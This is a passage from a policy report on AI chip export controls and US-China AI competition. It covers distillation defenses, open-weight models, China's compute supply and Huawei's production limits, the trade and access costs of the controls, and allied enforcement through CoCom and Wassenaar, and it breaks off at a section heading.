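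Secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers is risky when fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, and 24,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 21,600 distillers and about 50,000 innocent customers. SecureWorld points out that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting degraded answers. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but a company first has to identify them.

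These defenses can still slow a competitor, as the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model suggests. But a company that sells detailed answers to a billion people can't keep every answer from a competitor, so it can realistically aim only to make distillation slower and more expensive.

### Openness and its risks

BIS made a good case for open weights when it exempted them in 2025. Small companies can adapt a model to uses that large developers neglect, and BIS noted that many of the best translation applications came from small firms using open weights. Small research groups can study a model's safety without asking its developer, and can work on defenses against attacks that use AI. Governments can assess the risks for themselves. Much of this research is impossible through a hosted service, which lets outsiders see a model's answers but not how it produces them.

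The June order strengthened the argument that open models make users less dependent on suppliers. Customers all over the world lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because one government sent a letter to one company. A hospital or bank running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. Lawfare reports that two days after the order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's open model Qwen.

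This independence is only partial. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecommunications strategy of making customers dependent on everything around the product. A city that builds on Qwen can keep its current version forever, but it may come to rely on Alibaba for cloud services, support and the next version. Unlike the customer of a closed model, though, it can switch suppliers without losing the version it already has.

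The main argument for limits is that publication is permanent. A government can delay a release and allow it later, but it can't undo a release if the model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. This argument gets stronger as models improve. BIS's 2025 judgment depended on open models being well below the level that worried the agency, which promised to reconsider if the risks grew.

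Most proposals for limits would give up many of the benefits of openness. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would destroy the core of open access. It recommends judging each model separately. That would leave most open models unrestricted and reserve the hard decisions for the few that could help someone cause mass casualties.

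A short delay before publication may be the most useful limit. If a closed model can find serious software flaws, defenders have months to fix them before an open model catches up. A government could require developers to test their most capable models and warn those at risk before publishing the weights, without banning publication. The United States could impose this only on American developers and on foreign developers who care about the American market. Beijing would decide whether to impose it on the strongest open models, and could do so through the licensing step in its draft list if it chose to use that step for safety.

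## Have the controls changed who can build frontier AI?

Four years after the first US chip controls, Chinese companies still release models only months behind the best American ones, so the controls have not shut them out of frontier AI. The controls may still have delayed Chinese models, raised the cost of building them, or made them harder to offer to large numbers of users. These effects depend on how much computing power China has.

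### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk has made the fullest public count, covering chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100e (median) | 90% range | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, equal to 224,000 H100e |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Chips smuggled in 2025 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Huawei, with about 700,000 H100e |
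| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Data centers in Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Other published totals differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude smuggled chips and count rented chips as the cloud company's. On that basis, China has about 1.1 million H100e, between 5% and 6% of a world total of roughly 20 million. Chips physically in China, including smuggled ones, total 1.8 million H100e by ChinaTalk's count and about 2 million by Epoch AI's, or 9% to 10% of the world total. Adding rented chips brings China's share to 14%.

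China's official figure, given in a speech on the National Data Administration's website, was 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, which is close to the independent estimates, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips for large-scale training, and Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk is doubtful because of the delay in sending data to distant data centers, but training chips need fast links to each other, not to China. A reader suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

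IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts the United States' share at 75%, which would mean it had about 15 million H100e at the end of 2025. That is eight times what China had on its own territory and five times what China could use with rentals included.

The gap has probably grown since then. Epoch AI forecasts that in 2026 Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had at the end of 2025, and Huawei will make 880,000.

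### Why Huawei can't make more

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Other Chinese designers add fairly little. Alibaba's chip unit has sold about 470,000 chips, which ChinaTalk counts as equivalent to only 70,500 H100s.

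Even Huawei's output has depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its best 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, revealed processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Epoch AI says Huawei got about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, in breach of US controls. Some of the chips counted as Chinese in the table therefore contain processors obtained by evading the controls.

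The first limit on Chinese production is lithography. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can't buy EUV machines. It prints its finest features with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which slows production and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

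The second limit is yield, the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random across a wafer, a simple model gives:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, then at the same defect rate only 18% of 665 mm² pieces of silicon would work, and 35% of 400 mm² pieces. The Ascend 910C used two 665 mm² pieces, and the 950 uses two 400 mm² pieces. Huawei probably accepted less computing power per chip to get more working chips from each wafer.

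The tightest limit now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026, only about 240,000 have Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which is adequate for processing a user's prompt but much less suitable for generating the answer. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

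China's main memory maker, CXMT, plans to increase its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) many times over by 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the chips it made that year would have the computing power of about 1 million Nvidia H100s, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia's own chips. By then, the low performance of each Huawei chip would limit the company almost as much as the memory shortage.

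Forecasts of Chinese production in 2026 vary widely. IFP's comparison with possible H200 imports implies about 250,000 H100e, and Khawam's implies about 450,000. Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000 for Huawei alone is higher at least partly because it includes chips with foreign or slower memory. All three are small beside Nvidia's output, but CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* may overstate the gap. It argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output, whereas by Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia ships in 2026.

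Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that uses these chips. Its computing power is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, and its computing equipment needs 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. A server built with actual H100s needs about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Horinger has 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

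### Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia chips

China's chip shortage is partly its own government's choice. After the United States lifted its brief ban on the H20, China restricted imports of the chip, although Chinese companies had been buying it in large numbers.

The much more powerful H200 matters more. IFP reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than 2 million by January 2026, about twice what the US volume cap would allow. Those chips would provide more computing power than China had on its territory at the time. Nvidia made about 250,000 new H200s, then stopped in early March because Beijing had not approved the imports. It moved the factory capacity to newer chips for American customers. In mid-March Jensen Huang said approvals had come through and production would resume.

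Beijing has a reason to keep its companies from buying Nvidia chips, because those orders could go to Huawei, which needs demanding customers to improve its software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Forcing companies to use it may eventually fix that, but it would slow progress in the meantime.

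It is harder to judge the effect of the American controls because, since mid-2025, some of the gap in computing power has come from chips that the United States was willing to sell but China was reluctant to let in.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding better training methods, so reaching a given level of ability takes less computation each year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amount halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold each year, though the uncertainty was wide, at 5 to 14 months per halving.

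If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take a third of that in a year and a ninth in two years. A rule that limits a country's computing power can therefore keep it from training a model as good as today's best for only a fairly short time, even if nobody breaks the rule.

A developer with less computing power can reach the same ability by waiting for the requirement to fall:

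delay in years = ln(disadvantage) ÷ ln(yearly fall in the requirement)

With a tenfold disadvantage and a threefold fall each year, the delay is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

| Disadvantage in computing power | Requirement falls 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 years | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5-fold | 2.3 years | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 years | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Controls have diminishing returns because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the computing disadvantage. Raising that disadvantage from 5-fold to 10-fold would deny China half of its remaining computing power but add only about seven months of delay at the middle rate.

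Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency gains have two effects. More developers can afford to reach a given ability (the access effect), and every developer can do more with the computing power it already has (the performance effect). Because the leader uses the same improved methods on far more chips, it usually reaches new abilities first, and the others reach them later.

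Controls can therefore delay a dangerous ability, but can't permanently keep it from a country that keeps improving its methods. The value of a lead also depends on how much extra ability helps with a given task. If a Chinese model is good enough to help design a pathogen, it is dangerous even if American models are more capable.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. This is the best public measurement of how large the gap is in months.

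News reports more often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the difference in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because the gap between the best models shrinks as they approach full marks on a test, even if one is still far better at harder work. A 3% gap could therefore mean a lag of a few weeks or a year.

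CAISI's comparison also covers only released models, so the gap between the laboratories themselves may be larger than eight months.

Even so, eight months is much less than 2.1 years, partly because the 2.1-year example assumes a follower whose computing power never grows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If a Chinese laboratory's computing power for training grew at that rate, better methods and more chips together would raise its effective computing power 7.5-fold a year. A tenfold disadvantage would then mean a delay of 1.1 years, and a fivefold one, about the national gap with rentals included, would mean about 10 months.

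That is close to CAISI's figure, though the match is partly luck, because competing laboratories, not countries, train models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how little of a country's computing power one model needs. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming that Moonshot used as much training text as another Chinese developer. About 8,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that in three months. The main run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into developing a model, but even five times as many chips would be under 2% of China's total.

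Chinese developers can also learn from published research. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that they can learn from the answers of American models too.

The gap in computing power between the United States and China matters more after models are trained. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, and argued that the United States would still benefit from having far more chips. The prediction was premature, since CAISI found in November 2025 that the best Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, still lagged behind the leading American ones. But the argument about chips holds up well, because a country with five times the computing power can serve more customers, run more AI agents and try more experiments. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI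 as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though lower prices and weaker demand for business software probably explain part of that.

### Are Chinese laboratories short of chips?

People who run Chinese laboratories have often said that the controls hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported on this more cautious mood. Moonshot's fear that the time between its releases could double without overseas computing also suggests that the controls are a constraint.

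The companies have an interest in saying they lack chips, because it makes their models look more impressive and gives Beijing a reason to subsidize them and Washington a reason to think the controls are working. Their purchases are better evidence. The companies ordered 2 million H200s when Huawei's chips were available, and paid smugglers up to twice the normal price for Nvidia's.

The chip shortage has not concentrated Chinese AI in one or two companies with enough chips, nor has it reduced the number of Chinese companies near the frontier. CAISI noted in 2025 that this number was growing. Meituan, best known for food delivery, has since trained a large model, LongCat 2.0.

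### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

The opposite view is that the controls pushed China to make its own chips and use them better. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the US restrictions, though Huawei has an obvious interest in saying this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* makes the more modest claim that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and are starting to train them.

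The strongest example is LongCat, a model with 1.6 trillion weights that Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this claim technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. The model uses only about 3% of its weights for each token, so training it took only about 10^25 operations. It performs below the leading models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training.

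Chinese chips are also much closer to Nvidia's at running models than at training them. Cunningham estimates that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes three to five Huawei chips when answering users, but eight to ten when training a frontier model. A cluster of 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s would take five. Developers can therefore train such a model on domestic chips, but each failed experiment takes weeks instead of days.

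The controls contributed to this progress but did not start it. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019, the year the United States put the company on a trade blacklist. The bans on Nvidia's best chips then gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win, but controls on lithography equipment and high-bandwidth memory have kept it from making enough chips to supply them. The argument that controls push China towards self-reliance is therefore a good objection to restricting chip sales, but a much weaker one to restricting the equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers need.

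Chinese companies are also spending heavily on ways around those limits. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, which requires bonding machines that US controls mostly don't cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030.

It is even harder to say whether the controls made Chinese developers more efficient. On November 23, 2026, with its larger flagship model still delayed, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size, The Business Times reports. Chip scarcity may have encouraged the new design, but American companies also have strong reasons to cut their computing costs. Outsiders cannot compare how much computation Chinese and American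 developers need for the same result, because most developers no longer publish those figures.

The evidence so far suggests that the shortage is real and the self-reliance is partial. Both can be true, because companies that can't get enough of the best chips will work harder on alternatives. The two accounts differ on what would have happened without the controls and on what will happen next.

### What would settle the question

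The November 2026 rule on rented chips is the best test so far, because it threatens the largest source in ChinaTalk's count. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* predicts serious harm. If a chip shortage is holding Chinese laboratories back, their major releases should come further apart in 2027, and the eight-month lag that CAISI reported should lengthen. If domestic chips and better methods can make up for the lost computing, the lag should stay about the same. American companies are also making distillation harder, so a longer lag would not by itself show that chips were the cause. Comparing laboratories that lost a lot of rented computing with those that had little to lose would help identify the cause.

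Huawei's production in 2027 will also test the memory controls, since its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory should be gone by then. A stall would show that the controls work. If output kept rising without large-scale smuggling, Epoch AI's forecast would be too low and the self-reliance argument would be much stronger.

The most direct evidence would be a frontier model trained from the start on Chinese chips, with the training hours, chip count and failures published. It would be more convincing if the developer could have bought Nvidia chips at the usual price and chose not to. So far, Chinese companies have mostly chosen Huawei when they couldn't get enough Nvidia chips or when Beijing wouldn't let them buy more.

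## What do the controls cost in trade, research and access?

Chip controls reduce American companies' sales. Foreign buyers face delays and paperwork, and sometimes can't get the chips at all. The companies' losses appear in their accounts, but the effects on other countries and on researchers are harder to measure, partly because AI chips would be scarce and expensive even without export controls.

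### What sellers have lost

Nvidia has disclosed the largest losses. After BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, the company warned that sales to China and other affected destinations would "decline significantly" (King, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*, 2023). Those destinations had provided 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. Jensen Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (Associated Press, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026).

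The ban on the H20 in April 2025 was especially expensive. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. It also reported that it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. Those lost sales were roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise have sold in the two quarters. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its own chip for China. Both companies had designed these chips to stay within the US limits, and customers elsewhere could buy better ones.

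More recent losses are due mainly to Beijing. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company did not explain why. At the reported $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, while the US volume cap would have allowed roughly 900,000, worth $24 billion. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

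Even $2.4 billion was only 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter. That revenue was twice what it had been a year earlier and more than six times what it was when Nvidia gave its 2023 warning. The company expects $130 billion next quarter without any revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

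These figures probably overstate what Nvidia has lost, because it also earned money on chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Huang had put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero, but *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Reuters found $3.2 billion that raises questions about this. If the government gets better at stopping smuggling and rentals, Nvidia's real losses will grow.

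Chip companies also argue that losing revenue weakens their research. Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million, so every foreign sale helps pay for the next design, and customers who switch to Huawei help fund its designs instead.

Nvidia's accounts give this argument little support so far. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion a quarter, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter, so it is not short of money for research. Huang estimated in 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia that year. At the company's 75% gross margin, sales on that scale would bring in about $9 billion in gross profit a quarter. That would be enough to double its operating expenses, but it is only about a third of what the company returned to shareholders.

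### Do chips withheld from China go to someone else?

Refusing to sell a chip to China costs the seller very little if another customer would buy the same chip, or one made from the same materials. IFP examined whether this was true of the H200 in March 2026 and reached different conclusions for chips already in stock and those Nvidia had yet to make.

IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing stock to China would leave American buyers short. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to newer chips. But the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so people still wanted to use them. Chinese buyers were also paying less than the $30,000 to $34,000 that sellers asked online in the United States.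 Only Nvidia's private order books could show whether some American companies would have bought the stock at the Chinese price.

The evidence is much stronger for new production. H200s compete with newer chips for processor wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and suppliers of all three had more orders than they could fill. TSMC's chief executive said demand for one of its most advanced processes was three times its capacity, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand for its memory.

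An H200 uses six stacks of memory, and a B200 uses eight of the same type. If the supply of memory is fixed, then:

B200s delayed = H200s made × 6 ÷ 8

Making 100,000 H200s for China would therefore delay 75,000 B200s. China would gain 1.58 billion TPP, while Nvidia's other customers, mostly in the United States, would wait for 2.7 billion, 1.7 times as much. IFP treats this delay as a maximum because memory makers can expand production, though new factories take years to build.

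By the same calculation, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for China in early 2026 could have delayed up to 190,000 B200s. Any of those H200s that are among the chips stored in Hong Kong have so far been of no use to either country.

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. While the shortage lasts, American chip designers lose little by not selling to China. If supply catches up with demand, each refused sale will cost them more.

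The scarcity argument is weaker for companies that make chipmaking equipment. A Chinese factory may be the only likely buyer for a particular older machine, and China accounts for a larger share of these companies' sales. In October 2025 Applied Materials estimated that a new rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies would reduce its revenue by $600 million, about 2%, over the next fiscal year. The government suspended the rule a month later.

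### Countries outside the favored group

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, all other countries together have received about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022. The gap is growing, since the United States received 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported by yam News.

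Export controls did not cause most of this inequality. The national caps in the AI Diffusion Rule never took effect, and until November 2026 a Brazilian or Indonesian company without a Chinese parent could normally import Nvidia's best chips without a license. Most such companies lacked the money or the electricity, or had not placed orders as early as American cloud companies had.

Licensing matters more to countries that can afford the chips. The United States announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, but their leading AI companies, Humain and G42, didn't get permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each until November. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month delay reduces an order's share of the world's capacity by almost 40%.

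The Diffusion Rule would have had a much wider effect. It would have allowed each middle-tier country, whatever its size, a basic allocation of about 50,000 H100s over three years, which is less computing power than Huawei's Horinger data center has. That is one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every eight in Iceland. According to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a country could have doubled its allocation by adopting similar export controls, but the rule gave it no way to join the top tier.

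The rule would also have favored large companies over small ones. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) wrote that it would start a race for each country's quota, which start-ups might join only after others had used the quota up. Companies approved as validated end users would not have had to compete for the quota.

The firm gave the example of a data center operator in Mumbai that wants to build in Kenya and Israel. To qualify, the operator would need a separate approval for each country, and each government would need an arrangement with the United States. The operator would have to show that it, its parent and its subsidiaries had no ties to military or military intelligence users, even outside embargoed countries. It would also have to follow US rules on investing in China, account for its chips twice a year and keep records for five years. A large company could hire people to do this,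 but the cost might put a start-up off applying.

The November 2026 requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil sets no cap, but it is too new for anyone to know how long licenses will take. Suppliers may also become more cautious than the law requires. Nvidia's board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, and a Chinese analyst told the state-run Global Times that this could lead to "self-imposed restrictions" (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). The analyst was thinking of Nvidia's competitiveness, but the same caution could hurt lawful buyers in countries with a reputation for smuggling.

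### Universities and open research

Export controls can apply inside a laboratory even when nothing crosses a border. If an American company or university gives a foreign national controlled technology or source code, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or refugee. A Chinese doctoral student might need a license to see a company's unpublished instructions for building restricted chipmaking equipment. But the same student can normally train a model on the university's H100s, because running a program on a chip doesn't reveal how to make one.

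Most academic work is exempt from the controls because it counts as fundamental research. The exemption covers technology and software that come out of research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish them and have not accepted restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A university can therefore lose the exemption for a project by letting a sponsor veto its papers. The exemption doesn't cover equipment, or controlled information that a company supplies at the start of a project. For example, a professor in California can share unpublished results with a colleague in Beijing but needs a license to send the colleague an H100 chip.

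Nobody seems to have measured how much the chip controls have affected universities or international collaboration. Joint work between American and Chinese scientists appears to have been declining before the first controls in October 2022. The pandemic, visa restrictions and US investigations of scientists with ties to China also discouraged it, so a further decline would not necessarily be due to the chip controls. C4ADS's records of Chinese universities buying restricted chips through middlemen show that some universities wanted chips they could not easily get legally, but not how much research the controls prevented.

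Price is a more obvious problem for American universities. CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers. At the rental prices IFP reports, a project that needed 100,000 hours on H200s would have cost about $320,000 at the end of 2024 and $400,000 a year later. The controls probably ease this problem slightly for American researchers, because chips that can't go to China are available to other buyers. Researchers in countries that need licenses face the same high prices and may also face delays.

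Controls on models can interrupt research more suddenly. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with the government's order, all users, including researchers who relied on the models, lost access for nearly three weeks. There seems to be no public count of the affected projects.

There is little sign that the controls have reduced open-source work. Published code and weights are mostly exempt, and Chinese companies have released many open models despite their shortage of chips. Goujon and colleagues point out that DeepSeek published R1's weights along with details of its training, which helped open-source developers everywhere build models that reason step by step. The controls may have prevented other open models by leaving developers without enough chips to train them, but there is no way to count how many.

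### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Critics of strict controls often argue that buyers the United States turns away will choose Chinese chips, learn to use Chinese software and be hard to win back. They disagree with supporters of the controls about means as well as ends. Goujon and colleagues note that the Diffusion Rule was also meant to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. The rule would have attached conditions to access, including limits on Chinese equipment in data centers, whereas the critics would rely on selling more chips.

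Nvidia has lost ground in China, where the Associated Press reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have overtaken it. Permission to sell does not seem to be enough to win the market back. In 2026, Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. American controls probably made Beijing more determined to reduce that dependence, but lifting them would not remove its fear that the United States could impose them again.

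The main obstacle for Chinese chipmakers in other countries is that they have so little to sell. Even if Huawei exported a tenth of the output that Epoch AI expects for 2026, it would supply only 88,000 H100e. That is 0.4% of Nvidia's expected total and less than three leases the size of Tencent's in Japan. Exports would also leave fewer chips for Chinese companies, which can't get enough. Foreign buyers also face a legal risk, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls.

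The argument is stronger over the long term and for less demanding work. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, told the Global Times that "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all," meaning that weaker chips can often run finished models. Huawei moved its Ascend software to open-source development in September 2026, which could help outside developers adapt their programs to its chips. If they do, and if Chinese factories eventually produce surplus chips, Huawei could compete for buyers that the United States had kept waiting. American sellers would then regret turning away low-risk customers in Brazil or Thailand. Selling to China itself seems less likely to prevent that competition, because Beijing would still support Huawei.

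Chinese AI can also spread without Chinese chips. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged about 4% of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model. Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, soon offered R1 for only slightly more than DeepSeek did. A foreign company can therefore run a Chinese model on American chips, so preserving Nvidia's share of the chip market would not by itself make that company dependent on American AI.

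### Who decides who gets computing power?

Chip controls give the US government a large say in who can build data centers abroad and give a few companies an advantage in building them. The Diffusion Rule would have made approved American cloud companies keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The current rule lets American companies equip data centers in five countries without the license their local competitors need, and companies and governments in those countries had no vote on either rule.

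A government can also use this power for purposes other than security. CNAS notes that the chip shortage gives the United States more leverage, which it could use to stop smuggling or to win concessions in an unrelated trade dispute. The 25% tariff on chips bound for China already makes export permission a source of revenue. Even buyers in friendly countries have reason to worry about depending on a supplier whose government changes its rules every few months.

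Ownership of AI computing power would still be highly concentrated without the controls. The five largest owners' share of the world's total grew in 2024 and 2025, when most countries could import chips freely. Lifting every restriction would probably send more chips to China's largest technology companies, but few to universities or poorer countries.

Wider access also carries risks. Military and surveillance agencies would find it easier to get the chips, and more developers could train models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments would also have fewer ways to intervene if one of those developers behaved recklessly. These dangers are difficult to weigh against the opportunities lost when a hospital or start-up can't get enough computing power, especially since the dangers and the lost opportunities affect different people.

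One response is to spread control among more governments. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A coalition would reduce US power over its partners, but countries outside it would still be customers with no say in the rules.

The United States could also reduce some of these costs without allowing more sales to China. BIS could decide license applications by a fixed deadline, explain its refusals, and let local companies in the five countries earn the same exemption as American ones by accepting inspections. Faster decisions would require more staff, but they would cost little compared with the data centers delayed by pending applications.

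## Will allies and partner states enforce the same rules?

American controls depend on two groups of governments. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that China needs to produce advanced chips, and states in Southeast Asia and the Gulf host data centers full of exported chips. The Netherlands and Japan have adopted many of the US rules, though not all. The Southeast Asian host states mostly police chips leaving their territory and do much less about Chinese companies that rent chips there.

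### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members kept common lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request for an exception to sell a sensitive item.

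CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government licensed exports and enforced the rules itself, some more willingly than others. In the early 1980s the Norwegian company Kongsberg and a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers. In 1988 the US Congress responded by banning imports from the Toshiba subsidiary for three years.

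CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Members tell each other about some of the sales they refuse, though another member may still sell the same item to the same buyer.

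Any Wassenaar member can block a new control, but none can block another member's sale, as CoCom members could. Russia, a Wassenaar member, has been subject to Western chip controls since 2022, so it has no reason to help the others write new ones for China. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are not members. Singapore bases its control list largely on those of the multilateral groups, so deadlock in Wassenaar also keeps new chip controls from spreading to some non-members.

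Some Wassenaar members now adopt matching controls without waiting for Russia to agree. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and exempted exports to countries that had adopted the same controls. Coordinating controls this way takes a lot of patient negotiation, which BIS may no longer be able to do. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that BIS has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements.

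### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

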